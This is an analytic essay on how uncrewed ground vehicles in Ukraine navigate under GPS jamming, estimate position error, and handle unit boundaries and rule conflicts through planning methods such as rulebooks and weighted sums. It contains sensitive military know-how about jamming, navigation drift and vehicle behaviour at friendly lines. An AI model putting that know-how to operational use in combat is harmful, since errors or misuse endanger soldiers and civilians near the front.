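GPS jamming is routine in Ukraine. *Jamming that even satellites can hear* (2026), from the Ukrainian defense news site Militarnyi, treats it as common knowledge among signalers that GPS works only intermittently near the front, and reports as new that the interference reaches an altitude of 700 kilometers. Demarest (2023) reported in *Suppressed GPS in Ukraine fuels development of US Army navigation tech* that the US Army was already judging its own navigation equipment against conditions in the war three years earlier.

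Nobody seems to have published measurements of how far jamming has put UGVs off course there, so the evidence is indirect. In October 2026 the Ukrainian-Estonian company Farsight Vision presented a module that compares laser scans with a 3D model of the terrain when GPS fails. Its chief executive said the aim was to stop launching reconnaissance drones just to escort UGVs, according to Militarnyi's *Farsight Vision Presents Navigation Module for UGVs That Operates Without GPS* (2026). The escorts suggest that operators have trouble tracking a UGV from the vehicle alone, though lost GPS may be only part of the reason. The module helps a human operator locate the vehicle, but the article gives no error figures.

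Jamming GPS probably hurts today's remotely driven UGVs less than it would hurt autonomous ones, because an operator who recognizes a crossroads on the video can tell where the vehicle is without coordinates.

### Dead reckoning

Without satellite navigation, a vehicle can estimate its position by dead reckoning, which means adding its movements to its last known position. Wheel sensors measure distance by counting rotations, and gyroscopes measure changes of direction. The enemy can't jam either, but every small error carries over into later position estimates.

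When a wheel spins in mud, the odometer adds distance the vehicle hasn't covered. A gyroscope has a bias that makes it show a slight turn when there is none, and the bias changes with temperature. Heading errors cause the largest position errors over long distances. A vehicle whose heading is off by a steady 1 degree ends up about 17 meters to one side after a kilometer.

Hanani and Kipnis (2026), in *Robust Extended Kalman Filter for Land Navigation*, measured how bad this gets with cheap sensors. They drove an ordinary vehicle carrying an array of low-cost gyroscopes through the Israeli desert and withheld the GPS data for part of each drive. On the smoother drive, simply averaging 150 gyroscopes gave a typical heading error of 10 degrees after 200 seconds without GPS. On a rough unpaved road, vibration produced wild readings that corrupted the average, and averaging about 100 gyroscopes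 gave an error of 55 degrees, which makes the heading close to useless.

The paper's own method subtracts each sensor's estimated bias, discards the highest and lowest fifth of the readings and averages the rest. This greatly reduced the error on the rough road, to 9.4 degrees, but a steady error of that size would still put a vehicle 164 meters to one side after a kilometer. Better gyroscopes drift far less, but they may cost too much for a UGV that the enemy is likely to destroy.

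Cameras and laser scanners can also track movement by comparing each view with the one before, which is called visual or laser odometry. Cameras struggle in darkness, smoke and mist, and laser scanners have little to measure against in an open field. Lee and colleagues tested one system of each kind on 22 off-road runs, starting both from the correct position. The visual system's error ranged from 2.5 to 282 meters, and the laser system's from 3.3 to 727 meters. On some runs, either system would have been accurate enough to keep a vehicle inside its boundary, but a commander could not have known in advance which ones.

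### Matching the ground to a map

To stop drift from building up, software can compare what the vehicle's sensors detect with a map, an aerial photograph or an earlier scan. The best recent results off-road come from methods that do this continuously.

Lee and colleagues' software keeps 128 guesses of the vehicle's position and heading. It turns the camera's view into an overhead picture of the ground, compares this with the satellite photograph at each guess, and gives more weight to the guesses that match best. Its average error on the same 22 runs was 3.1 meters, and its worst was 7.6 meters. On the routes with tree cover, it was about as accurate as GPS or slightly better.

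*Road Similarity-Based BEV-Satellite Image Matching for UGV Localization* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a laser scanner and cameras to locate a ground vehicle in the mountains of northwest China. Over 5.2 kilometers, laser and inertial odometry alone had an average error of 24.5 meters. Matching against a satellite map reduced the average error to 3.8 meters, and it was 3.4 meters on a separate 10-kilometer drive.

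Most of the remaining error was along the trail. On the 10-kilometer drive, the estimate averaged 0.9 meters to the side of the vehicle's true track, because the software can locate the middle of a trail from its edges. A long straight stretch looks much the same throughout, so the software has few cues to how far along it the vehicle is. This larger error affects judging whether the vehicle has crossed a phase line or limit of advance that runs across the trail, while the smaller sideways error is mainly what matters for a boundary beside it. The method also needs a visible trail, which a vehicle driving around a bog may not have.

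A single picture gives a much poorer position. Deuser, Mortimer and colleagues (2026), in *GOOSELoc*, tested this with 9,356 scenes from roads, fields and forest tracks near Munich. The software had to find the vehicle in an aerial photograph about 205 meters across. The best method had a median error of 14.1 meters even with a rough heading to start from, and 22.2 meters without one. Deuser and colleagues call such errors "far from deployment-grade."

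Without that rough heading, the software also sometimes estimated that the vehicle was facing backward, because a forest road looks similar in both directions, especially in laser scans. Near a boundary, this error would make a line on the vehicle's left appear to be on its right, and a monitor meant to steer away from the line would steer toward it.

Another way to limit drift is to assume that the vehicle is on its planned route. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Constrained Robust Fusion Estimation for MEMS/GNSS Integrated Navigation of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, did this with a car in a long expressway tunnel in China. Positions estimated by dead reckoning strayed up to 386 meters from the route. Matching the shape of the recent track to the route reduced the maximum to 23 meters. But these figures measure distance from the route rather than from the car's true position, which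 favors a method that pulls its estimates toward the route.

That assumption suits a tunnel, where a car can't leave the road. It is riskier for a vehicle that may have to detour. If a UGV drives north around the wood on a path much like its planned one, the software might place it back on the route, on B Company's ground. Cui and colleagues include checks that reject poor matches, but they warn that parallel tunnels, long straight roads and junctions can still cause errors.

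All these methods fail if the map and the ground differ too much. Sun and colleagues found that matching by color alone gave a sideways error of 1 meter in summer and 12 meters in winter. Comparing how road-like each patch of ground was, instead of its color, kept the winter error to 0.7 meters. In the Munich tests, the best method did slightly better in winter than in summer even though the photographs all showed summer, probably because leaves hid the ground from above.

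Shells and floods change the ground more than winter does. Artillery can reduce the edge of a wood to stumps in an afternoon, and a flooded meadow looks like a lake. None of these tests took place on such ground, so errors at the front line would probably be larger. A fresh scan helps, though it doesn't show craters made after it was taken. The Ukrainian UGV that drove nearly 20 kilometers by itself in November 2026 had a fresh scan, and according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, this left its crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones.

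Map matching can also fail if it starts after the position estimate has drifted too far for the software to find the correct match. In a parking-garage test in *Look to Locate* (2025), a basic version of map matching worked on one drive, with an error of 1.7 meters. On another drive it failed for this reason, and the estimate kept drifting until the error reached 20 meters. A vehicle that crosses a kilometer of featureless mud may have the same problem when it reaches mapped ground.

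### The line on the map and the river on the ground

So far the map has shown the line in the right place. Suppose instead that the boundary follows a river, with A Company to the north and B Company to the south, and that the map shows the river 40 meters north of its actual course.

B Company's UGV relies on the boundary's map coordinates, so it can ford the river and drive another 40 meters before its software detects the boundary. A Company's soldiers can see the river and expect nobody from B Company on their side of it. Both companies therefore treat the same strip as their own, and it covers four hectares per kilometer of river.

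If the map shows the river 40 meters too far south, a UGV approaching from the south stops 40 meters short of the water. A Company stays north of the river, so neither company watches that strip, and an enemy patrol could use it to get between them.

Neither problem arises if both companies define the line by the river, or if both define it by the coordinates. Using the same definition as a neighbor therefore matters more than using the better one. If the definitions differ, perfectly accurate positioning on the UGV would not help, because the companies would still disagree about where the line was.

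*FM 3-90* defines a phase line as a feature and a boundary as a line that normally follows features. For a phase line along a river, this favors the river over its recorded coordinates, but neither definition covers what to do when the two disagree. The feature should usually govern movement, provided that the order names it and both neighbors can see it. Soldiers will go by the river even if the data file puts the line elsewhere, and they can still find the river when GPS is jammed.

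Coordinates are better where there is no usable feature, as in the desert in 1991, when headquarters used map grid lines. They are also better if the feature has changed. After a flood, for example, one company might treat the old bank as the line and the other the edge of the water.

The main argument for coordinates in other cases is that artillery uses them. Suppose the canal beyond the farm runs 40 meters east of where the map shows it. A scout UGV that drives up to the real canal, as its order allows, will be 40 meters past the mapped line. If the gunners plotted their targets on the far bank from the same map, their shells could land on the UGV. Letting the feature govern is safe only if someone measures where it runs and sends the corrected coordinates to everyone who plans fire.

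The order should therefore state which definition applies, and the vehicle's data record needs a field for it. If the feature governs, the record must also specify which edge, such as the south bank. A vehicle that detects a mismatch can report it and stay on its own side of both lines until the headquarters that drew the line settles the matter. This may leave a strip unwatched for a while, but it keeps the vehicle out of its neighbor's ground.

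A vehicle can also measure its distance to a feature-defined line directly. If a laser scanner detects the bank 20 meters ahead, the vehicle is 20 meters from the line, however far its estimated coordinates have drifted. But the software has to recognize the right feature. With 30 meters of drift, it could mistake a drainage ditch near the canal for the canal itself.

### How much of a 60-meter corridor is left

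Position error reduces the room a vehicle has to drive, even if the vehicle never crosses a line. *FM 3-90* describes an infiltration lane, a strip in which a unit picks its own route. The sides act as boundaries, and a unit that leaves the lane risks being hit by friendly fire. A UGV might have such a lane 60 meters wide, with coordinates defining both sides.

The planner has to keep the vehicle's estimated position far enough from each side to allow for two things, the error in that estimate and the distance the vehicle needs to stop. For the UGV in the earlier example, moving at 5 meters per second, the stopping distance is 8.75 meters. With a position error of 3 meters,

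margin = 3 + 8.75 = 11.75, or about 12 meters on each side

usable width = 60 − 2 × 12 = 36 meters.

Suppose the enemy jams GPS and the vehicle continues by dead reckoning, with an error that grows by 1 percent of the distance driven. After 3 kilometers the error may be 30 meters, so the margin is 38.75 meters on each side. The two margins add up to 77.5 meters, which is wider than the 60-meter lane, so the vehicle has no room to drive in it.

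The same calculation works for some of the measured errors:

| Source of the position | Error | Margin on each side | Usable width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation in the open (assumed) | 3 m | 12 m | 36 m |
| GPS on the worst tree-covered route of Lee and colleagues | 8.2 m | 17 m | 26 m |
| A single match to an aerial photograph, from Deuser and colleagues | 14.1 m | 23 m | 14 m |
| Dead reckoning for 3 km with 1% drift (assumed) | 30 m | 39 m | None |

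The measured rows overstate the usable width because they use typical errors, and a margin has to cover unusual ones. Half of the errors in the Munich tests were larger than 14.1 meters. Even in the first row, if 3 meters is the standard deviation of a normally distributed sideways error, the vehicle will be more than 3 meters off about a third of the time. A 9-meter margin would cover all but about 0.3 percent of cases but reduce the usable width from 36 meters to about 24.

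In another respect, the calculation is too strict, because it treats the whole error as sideways and assumes that the vehicle might turn straight toward the edge at full speed. Driving more slowly shortens the stopping distance, which would help in the first three rows but not in the last, where the position error alone equals half the width of the lane. In that case, even a parked vehicle whose estimated position is the exact middle of the lane might be at the edge.

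With 1 percent drift, no usable lane remains after about 2.1 kilometers, when the error reaches 21.25 meters. The vehicle can prevent this by correcting its position estimate as it drives. Armies already use checkpoints, chosen points on the ground that help units stay oriented. If the vehicle could recognize a surveyed road junction every kilometer and reset its estimate there, the drift would never exceed 10 meters and at least 22 meters of the lane would remain usable.

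Without such a correction, a planner that treats both sides of the lane as hard constraints will find no route, even if the ground is passable. The vehicle's true error may be only 5 meters, which would leave it plenty of room, but the software can't distinguish that from an error of 30 meters. A wider margin helps keep the vehicle out of its neighbor's ground, but it also makes the vehicle more likely to stop in its own, perhaps in view of the enemy.

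## When terrain leaves no permitted route

Terrain can leave a planner without a route, as wide error margins can even on open ground. Suppose B Company has taken the farm, and one of its platoons holds a corner of land where a stream runs into the canal. A supply UGV is bringing the platoon ammunition along a track that crosses the stream at a ford, but after a night of rain the ford is under a meter of fast water. If the boundary and the limit of advance are hard constraints, and every other crossing lies beyond one of them, the UGV has no permitted route to the platoon.

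In this case the order is sound, but the ground inside the lines is impassable. Sometimes the order's own rules conflict. The 3rd Armored Cavalry's orders in 1991 set a southern boundary and then put two checkpoints south of it. A planner that had to stay within the boundary and reach the checkpoints would find no route, even across flat, empty desert. Software can look for such conflicts before the vehicle leaves by running the planner on a map with no obstacles. If the planner finds no route there, someone needs to correct the order.

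A vehicle may also detect too late that it has no permitted route. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that is overtaking a long truck when it comes to a no-overtaking sign. Because the planner didn't look far enough ahead, the car no longer has room to finish overtaking or drop back. A UGV moving at 5 meters per second can usually stop in time. It is more likely to detect the problem late because a new position fix shows that it has been inside A Company's wood for the last minute, or because its permission to be there has expired. In either case it is already breaking the rule, whichever route it takes next.

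### What "no route found" means

A planner may fail to find a route because there isn't one or because it didn't search well enough. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025) explain in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* that a complete planner either finds a route or correctly reports that none exists, but such planners are hard to build. Many robots instead use sampling-based planners, which try random positions and connect those that the robot can drive between. Given enough time, such a planner will find a route if there is one. If there isn't, it can run forever, so it is given a time limit, but reaching that limit doesn't prove that no route exists.

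A planner that divides the map into cells can prove that no route exists on its grid. It marks the vehicle's cell, then every open cell next to a marked one, until there are no more to mark. If the platoon's cell is still unmarked, there is no route. Thomas and colleagues use the same principle for robot arms, which have far too many possible positions to check one by one. Their software starts with every position open, adds obstacles in batches, and stops when the obstacles found so far separate the start from the goal. They suggest running an ordinary planner alongside it, so that one program looks for a route while the other tries to prove that there is none.

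A ground vehicle is an easier case because an area of 30 square kilometers contains only 48,000 cells 25 meters wide, and a computer can check them all in well under a second. But a search with cells that large can miss a narrow route. If a firm causeway 4 meters wide crosses a bog, a program that blocks every cell containing bog will also block the causeway and report that there is no route, even though a driver could see one. Before a vehicle reports that its task is infeasible, it should search again with smaller cells, at least around the obstacle.

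The map may also be wrong about the obstacle. The National Research Council reported in 2002 that ground robots could detect standing water but not estimate its depth. A cautious programmer would mark all such water as impassable, and the vehicle would then stop even at puddles it could cross.

A failure report is more useful if it names the obstacles blocking the route. *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (Rath, Jindal and Thomas, 2026) describes a method that traces the surfaces separating the start from the goal and lists the obstacles that form them. In tests on simulated robot arms, it took seconds for an arm with four joints and under four minutes for one with five. The method also depends on resolution and can miss narrow passages.

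If a programmer entered the military lines as obstacles, a similar method could report that the flooded stream, the boundary and the limit of advance together block the route. An officer reading this would know which of the three a headquarters can move. A related method, minimum constraint removal, looks for the smallest number of obstacles whose removal would open a route. It would count the flooded stream and the boundary as one obstacle each, although a radio call can get permission to cross the boundary and only dry weather or engineers can make the ford passable.

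### Stop, wait, do less or break a rule

The simplest response is for the vehicle to stop on permitted ground and report. This keeps the vehicle within its bounds and leaves the decision to someone who knows more. It works badly if the link is down or the load is urgent, such as ammunition needed on the far side of a stream.

Waiting makes sense if the obstacle is likely to go away. The water may fall by noon, and a column blocking the road will probably be gone in ten minutes. The vehicle also needs a deadline, or it could wait all day. Waiting seldom helps when two rules conflict, unless one of them is due to expire.

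The vehicle could also pursue a lesser goal, such as unloading on the near bank so that soldiers can haul the boxes across on a rope. Whether that is good enough depends on why the platoon needs the ammunition, so the order should list acceptable substitutes. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) shows the risk of letting software choose its own substitutes. In a simulated search and rescue, one program broke no rules and saved more victims than two of the others. But it completed relatively few of its assigned rescues, because it abandoned the assigned victim when other rescues offered more value. A supply UGV built this way might deliver the platoon's ammunition to a unit that was easier to reach.

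The same experiment showed that obeying a rule can help with the task. A program forbidden to enter hazardous areas completed 81 percent of its assigned rescues, against 73 percent for one with no rules. Hazards in this simulation caused delays, so the longer way around was often quicker. Obeying a line on an overlay won't always save time, since the shortcut through A Company's wood might be good ground.

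The last option is to break a rule, which an order can permit in advance. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, describes a rule against crossing a solid line, with an exception for passing a stalled vehicle carefully. Exceptions like this are easy to check, but nobody can write one for every combination of flood, wreck and line. When no exception applies, the software needs a general method of choosing which rule to break and by how much.

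### Minimum-violation planning

When a minimum-violation planner can't satisfy every rule, it looks for the plan that breaks them least. *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem for robots that have a task to complete under safety rules. In a companion paper, *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013), each instruction is a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "always stay south of the boundary" and "eventually reach the platoon." The robot earns a reward for each formula it satisfies, and the algorithm finds the plan with the highest total reward.

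Adding up rewards can lead the algorithm to sacrifice a more important constraint for several lesser ones. Suppose that respecting the limit of advance earns 10 points, while respecting the boundary and arriving on time earn 6 each. If the vehicle can respect the limit only by giving up the other two, the algorithm will break the limit, because 12 is more than 10. The rewards are also all or nothing, so once the vehicle has to cross a line, it loses no more points by going a kilometer past it than by going one meter.

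The planner described in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) drove a real golf cart. The cart left its lane to pass a stalled vehicle and then returned to it, even though the road curved and the shortest route to the goal ran through the oncoming lane.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible scheme, developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance and a higher score means a worse violation. For a speed limit, the score could be the number of seconds spent above it. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. The scheme deliberately has no concept of infeasibility, so the car still has to pick the least bad outcome when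 every outcome violates some rule.

When the rulebook ranks all its rules from top to bottom, the comparison follows lexicographic order, which works like alphabetical order. The software compares two routes on the highest rule first and chooses the one with the lower score. It uses the second rule only if the routes tie on the first.

A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked, and developers can add priorities later. Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is guaranteed to preserve existing preferences only if it ranks below all the other rules. Adding rules at the bottom would suit an army, where each headquarters adds its own measures to those set by higher headquarters. A battalion's additions could then never reverse a choice that the brigade's rules had settled.

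### Two detours around a flooded ford

The UGV at the ford has two detours. It can drive around the source of the stream, which is in A Company's wood, but it would have to cross the boundary and drive 200 meters on A Company's ground. It can also follow a track that crosses the canal on one bridge and returns on another, but 50 meters of that route are beyond the limit of advance. If it takes neither detour, it can halt at the ford.

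Suppose the commander ranks the limit of advance first, the boundary second and the delivery third. The other two options score zero on the first rule, but the canal route scores 50, so it is eliminated. On the second rule, the wood scores 200 and halting scores zero, so the vehicle halts, and the third rule doesn't affect the choice.

Now suppose a programmer uses a weighted sum instead, which multiplies each violation by a weight and adds the results. The programmer also thinks the limit matters most, so each meter past it adds 3 penalty points and each meter across the boundary adds 1. Failing to deliver adds 500. The canal route totals 3 × 50 = 150 points, the wood totals 1 × 200 = 200, and halting totals 500. The vehicle takes the canal route, which the strict ranking ruled out first, because it has the lowest total.

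| Option | Past the limit | Across the boundary | Delivered? | Cost if the limit's weight is 3 | Cost if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the wood | 0 m | 200 m | Yes | 200 | **200** |
| Over the canal | 50 m | 0 m | Yes | **150** | 250 |
| Halt at the ford | 0 m | 0 m | No | 500 | 500 |

If the programmer raises the limit's weight from 3 to 5, the canal route counts as 250 meters and the vehicle goes through the wood. The choice of route changes at a weight of 4, and the order gives the programmer no basis for setting the weight above or below that. The choice also depends on the ground. If the way through the wood were 140 meters instead of 200, the vehicle would take it even at the original weight of 3.

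The strict ranking is easier to predict, but it depends heavily on where the delivery ranks. If every line ranks above the task, the vehicle will always halt when it finds no permitted route, because halting crosses no lines. Hard constraints would produce the same result, so the ranking makes a difference only if the task outranks at least one line. With the limit first, the delivery second and the boundary third, the vehicle crosses the boundary and goes through the wood. The commander therefore has to decide which lines are worth crossing to deliver this load of ammunition, and the answer might be different for a load of tents.

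Strict ranking can also give absurd results. Under that last order of priority, a route that goes 10 centimeters past the limit of advance ranks below one that runs for 3 kilometers through A Company's ground. A vehicle whose position estimate is accurate only to within 3 meters can't detect a 10-centimeter overrun.

A more basic problem with both methods is that distance is a poor measure of harm. At 5 meters per second, the vehicle would spend 10 seconds beyond the canal and 40 seconds in the wood. Those 10 seconds beyond the canal are harmless if the guns are not firing, but could be fatal if they are shelling the far bank. The danger in the wood depends mostly on whether A Company's gunners know the vehicle is coming. If A Company agrees to let it through, the route through the wood breaks no rule, but neither calculation includes the option of asking.

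### Results from simulated roads

The recent tests of these methods involve cars on roads. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for such planners, tests them against ranked rules, such as those on collisions, speed limits and staying in lane. A lane marking resembles a boundary in some ways, but a driver has no one to ask for permission to cross it.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz et al., 2026) ranks all its rules in strict order. In its introductory example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle, and making progress ranks above staying in lane. If the order were reversed, the car would stay behind the broken-down vehicle.

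They partly solve the problem of tiny differences by sorting violations into bands. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 kilometer an hour might fall in the same band, and the planner would then compare the options on the next rule. But full compliance has its own band, so even a 10-centimeter crossing would count as worse than none. The rule itself would have to allow for position error. The bands also let the software combine all the scores into a single number for the planner to minimize. Each score acts like a digit in that number. A difference in the hundreds outweighs any difference in the tens and units, so the rules keep their ranking.

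Halder and colleagues compared this with the usual approach, which finds the best score on the top rule, holds it fixed, and goes on to the next rule. In a test with 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios and 12 rules, the usual approach failed to find a solution in 51.3 percent of the scenarios and took 4.9 seconds on average in the rest. Their own method took 0.38 seconds, and where both worked, the results were nearly identical. The failures look like another case of an incomplete search. In principle a solution always existed, because the best plan from one step already satisfies everything the next step requires, but the random search didn't find one again.

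*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum. It sorts the rules into four tiers, with safety at the top and efficiency at the bottom, and gives each tier a far larger weight than the one below. Trades between tiers are therefore rare but possible, since a large enough gain in a low tier can outweigh a violation in a high one. Very small violations also add almost no penalty, because the penalty grows with the square of the violation.

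In 150 simulated scenarios built from recorded traffic, the controller followed 16 safety and traffic rules practically as well, on average, as a replay of the human drivers. But it did worse on a few rules, mostly in the hardest scenarios. Its compliance was 2.9 percentage points lower than the replay's on the rule about surfaces a car can't drive on, and 2.1 points lower on staying within the drivable area. A UGV would need similar rules near a bog. The simulator also gave the controller its exact position, which no UGV at the front will have.

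The controller takes a median of 28 milliseconds per decision, and ten times a second it logs how far it relaxed each rule. An army would want such a log whichever method it chose, because if a UGV turned up on A Company's ground, an investigator could find out whether the planner had relaxed the boundary rule or the position estimate was wrong.

Halder and colleagues think a planner should need approval to break rules. In their design, the car first looks for a plan that satisfies every rule and may try to repair one that doesn't. If this fails, it computes a minimum-violation plan, which a remote safety operator or a separate checking program should approve. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe maneuver that at least avoids a collision.

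The same arrangement would suit the supply UGV. It could halt at the ford, send an officer both detours with their violations listed separately, and let the officer choose. The officer would need to see the distances of 200 meters and 50 meters themselves, because a total of 150 or 200 would not show which line the vehicle would cross.

### Rules for a vehicle that is already across

A vehicle that has already crossed a line needs a different kind of rule, one that applies only because another rule has been broken. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, a term from Roderick Chisholm's 1963 paper *Contrary-to-duty imperatives and deontic logic*.

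In Chisholm's example, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets it out, Jones ought to go and help his neighbors. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. A UGV could have four statements of the same form in its software:

1. The vehicle ought to stay south of the boundary.
2. It ought to be that if the vehicle stays south, it keeps radio silence.
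3. If the vehicle is not south of the boundary, it ought to radio A Company.
4. The vehicle is not south of the boundary.

All four statements can be true together, and an officer would have no trouble following them. But they lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic, a common formal system for reasoning about obligations. Statements 1 and 2 imply that the vehicle ought to keep radio silence, while 3 and 4 imply that it ought to use the radio. Software using this logic could reach either conclusion, depending on which pair of statements it processed first.

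Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution to the contrary-to-duty paradox. Thomason argues that there is no single solution because the paradox combines several separate problems. A programmer has to solve only one of them, deciding which rules apply to a vehicle in its present position. One family of solutions listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* adds time, and a state machine does much the same. In the state "inside," the vehicle makes no call. When it crosses the boundary, it enters the state "across" and must call A Company.

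The state "across" can't simply drop the original rule, or the vehicle would have no reason to leave the wood or avoid going deeper. Halder and colleagues note that if the score is the greatest distance outside the lane, a car that returns and a car that stays out can score the same. Under that score, a UGV that has been 40 meters into the wood would gain nothing by coming back. Their own score combines distance with time, so leaving sooner improves it.

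Other people may also have new duties once the vehicle has crossed. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds this pattern in EU law, where a breach by a body that assesses AI systems creates an obligation involving the authority that oversees that body. If a UGV reports that it is in A Company's wood, B Company's headquarters has to make sure that A Company's gunners know, even if the vehicle has contacted them itself.

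### The nearest way back

The shortest route back is sometimes the wrong one for a vehicle that has crossed a boundary, but a barrier function left switched on would push the vehicle that way. Suppose a position fix shows the UGV 40 meters inside A Company's ground. The boundary is 8 seconds away at 5 meters per second, but the bog lies in between. The route back along the vehicle's own tracks is 260 meters and takes 52 seconds, but that ground has just carried its weight. If the vehicle takes the short way and gets stuck, it may be on A Company's ground for hours.

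The position fix might also be wrong, so the software should check it against another sensor before acting on it. A vehicle that tries to return to its own area because of a false fix could instead drive out of that area and into its neighbor's.

The best response also depends on which line the vehicle has crossed. In A Company's wood, where the gunners are the main danger, it should normally stop, warn A Company and agree on a way out. Beyond a limit of advance, the main danger may be friendly shells, and the vehicle would remain exposed to them if it stopped to wait for an answer, so it should normally start back at once along its own tracks and report while moving.

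"Normally" leaves room for exceptions, such as when a UGV carrying a wounded soldier is 30 meters from a dressing station on A Company's side. The data record for each line therefore needs another field for what the vehicle should do if it is already across, and the officer who writes the order should fill it in. A vehicle that can't determine whether it has crossed the boundary can follow the same instruction, since an unnecessary call to A Company takes only a minute of somebody's time.

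## When enemy action makes obeying the line costly or impossible

An enemy can use the time a vehicle spends waiting to take aim, whereas a flooded ford stays the same while the vehicle waits. Enemy action can also make it impossible for a vehicle to obey a line, which calls for a different response than when obeying is possible but would cause too much loss.

### Unable to obey, or able only at a price

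Suppose B Company's supply UGV is in A Company's wood with permission, and a drone breaks one of its tracks ten minutes before the permission ends, so it can't leave in time. It would be just as stuck if the enemy had scattered mines across the only way out. If enemy tanks took all the ground up to B Company's rear boundary, the enemy would hold all the ground the vehicle was permitted to use.

A rule against being across the line can't help here, because the vehicle has no way to comply. A Company needs to know that the vehicle is in its wood, and B Company needs to send someone to fetch it. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*, describes how two local people on bicycles stopped and hauled a UGV out with a rope. Mud rather than the enemy had stopped that vehicle, but a broken track would have left it just as dependent on other people.

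Suppose the UGV is undamaged and reaches the boundary with an enemy drone overhead. It can obey by stopping, even if the drone then destroys it. To distinguish this case from one where the vehicle cannot obey, the planner can first look for any action that keeps the vehicle inside its lines, ignoring what the enemy might do to it. If there is none, the vehicle cannot obey. If there is one, the loss from obeying is the difference between the expected result of the best action available and that of the best action that obeys. A planner that skips the first step might report "no permitted route" whenever the permitted ground is dangerous, and the officer reading the report wouldn't know that the vehicle had a choice.

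Obeying the line may mean losing only the vehicle, or also the people it protects. Suppose an armed UGV is covering the platoon by the stream when enemy fire drives the platoon north into A Company's wood. If the UGV stops at the boundary, the platoon loses its cover while under fire. Obeying the line may also mean missing an opportunity. A scout UGV at the canal might find a bridge intact and unguarded, ten minutes before the enemy blows it up. Only someone who knows the wider plan can estimate how valuable that bridge is.

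### The argument for never crossing

A commander could forbid autonomous vehicles to cross these lines without permission in any circumstances, even where a good soldier would cross. The argument for such a rule has three premises:

1. A vehicle without a crew can afford to stop.
2. Neighboring units plan their movement and fire on the assumption that the line holds.
3. Software can't reliably judge when the commander would approve a crossing.

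A fixed rule to stop at the line is better than the vehicle's own judgment if stopping does little harm, crossing endangers people who had no say in it, and the vehicle can't identify the rare cases in which crossing would be right. The rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, but it is also easier to enforce, because a runtime monitor can check the vehicle's position but not whether the commander would have agreed to the crossing.

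A vehicle that may not cross a line may still move away from it, and can often turn back or hide.

### What it costs to stop

The first premise is right about the vehicle itself. Mines, FPV drones, small-arms fire, broken communications and difficult terrain frequently destroy Ukrainian UGVs, but as Bidochko points out, losing one doesn't add a casualty. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) puts the price of an armed one at $10,000 to $30,000, and Axe reports that Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. Saving the crew's lives would be a good excuse for crossing a boundary, but it doesn't apply to an empty UGV.

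The premise fails when soldiers depend on the vehicle, as some Ukrainian units now do heavily. According to Bidochko, UGVs carry out up to 90 percent of deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, and the 3rd Assault Brigade says they handle all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and the dead. If one of these vehicles stops short, soldiers may run out of water or a wounded man may wait another night for evacuation.

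Commanders may also send people in the vehicle's place. Vivdych reports Ukraine's claim that UGV losses have forced Russia to use troops and armor for supply runs. The claim comes from the side that inflicted the losses, but it is plausible because someone still has to deliver the supplies.

The harm from halting at a line is clearest in evacuations. Russian drones and artillery attack the UGVs that fetch the wounded, and *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) describes an evacuation that took four of them. Near Pokrovsk, another UGV took a direct hit from an FPV drone and still brought out two wounded soldiers in a six-hour mission, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground drone takes direct FPV hit*. If that vehicle had halted at a boundary on the way back, the two soldiers would have been left in the open, exposed to more drones.

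Wounded passengers don't automatically justify a crossing, because they would also be in danger if A Company's gunners opened fire. But they do affect whether the vehicle should cross. An evacuation UGV drives out empty and returns with a casualty, so the order could give it a strict rule on the way out and a looser one on the way back.

### Warning the neighbors

The second premise weakens if the neighbors hear about the crossing in time. At 73 Easting, Eagle Troop's leaders protected their troop by talking to Iron Troop on Iron's radio net. But the warning has to reach the gunners, and a message to their headquarters may not reach them.

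The shooting of the American engineers in 1991 shows where such a message can stall. The afternoon before, a liaison officer drove across the corps boundary and found the neighboring brigade's supply route, with a broken-down vehicle on it that may have been the engineers' carrier, though GAO doesn't establish this. At dusk he told a captain at the 3rd Armored Cavalry's forward command post. At 6:20 p.m. the regiment nevertheless told its squadrons that there were no units to the south, and 36 minutes later that there might be. The two units had stopped coordinating along the boundary the day before, when the brigade passed the regiment's nearest squadron and got 18 kilometers ahead of it. When the squadron came upon the engineers, some of its soldiers, including crew members in its commander's Bradley, recognized American vehicles before the fatal shots. Even so, the engineers weren't identified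 as American troops until about 25 minutes after the first mistaken report of Iraqis.

If a warning takes four minutes to go from B Company through the battalion to A Company and on to a gunner, a UGV moving at 5 meters per second that sends it while crossing the boundary will be 1.2 kilometers inside A Company's ground when the gunner hears it. The vehicle has to send the warning well before it reaches the line, or wait to cross until A Company confirms that its gunners know.

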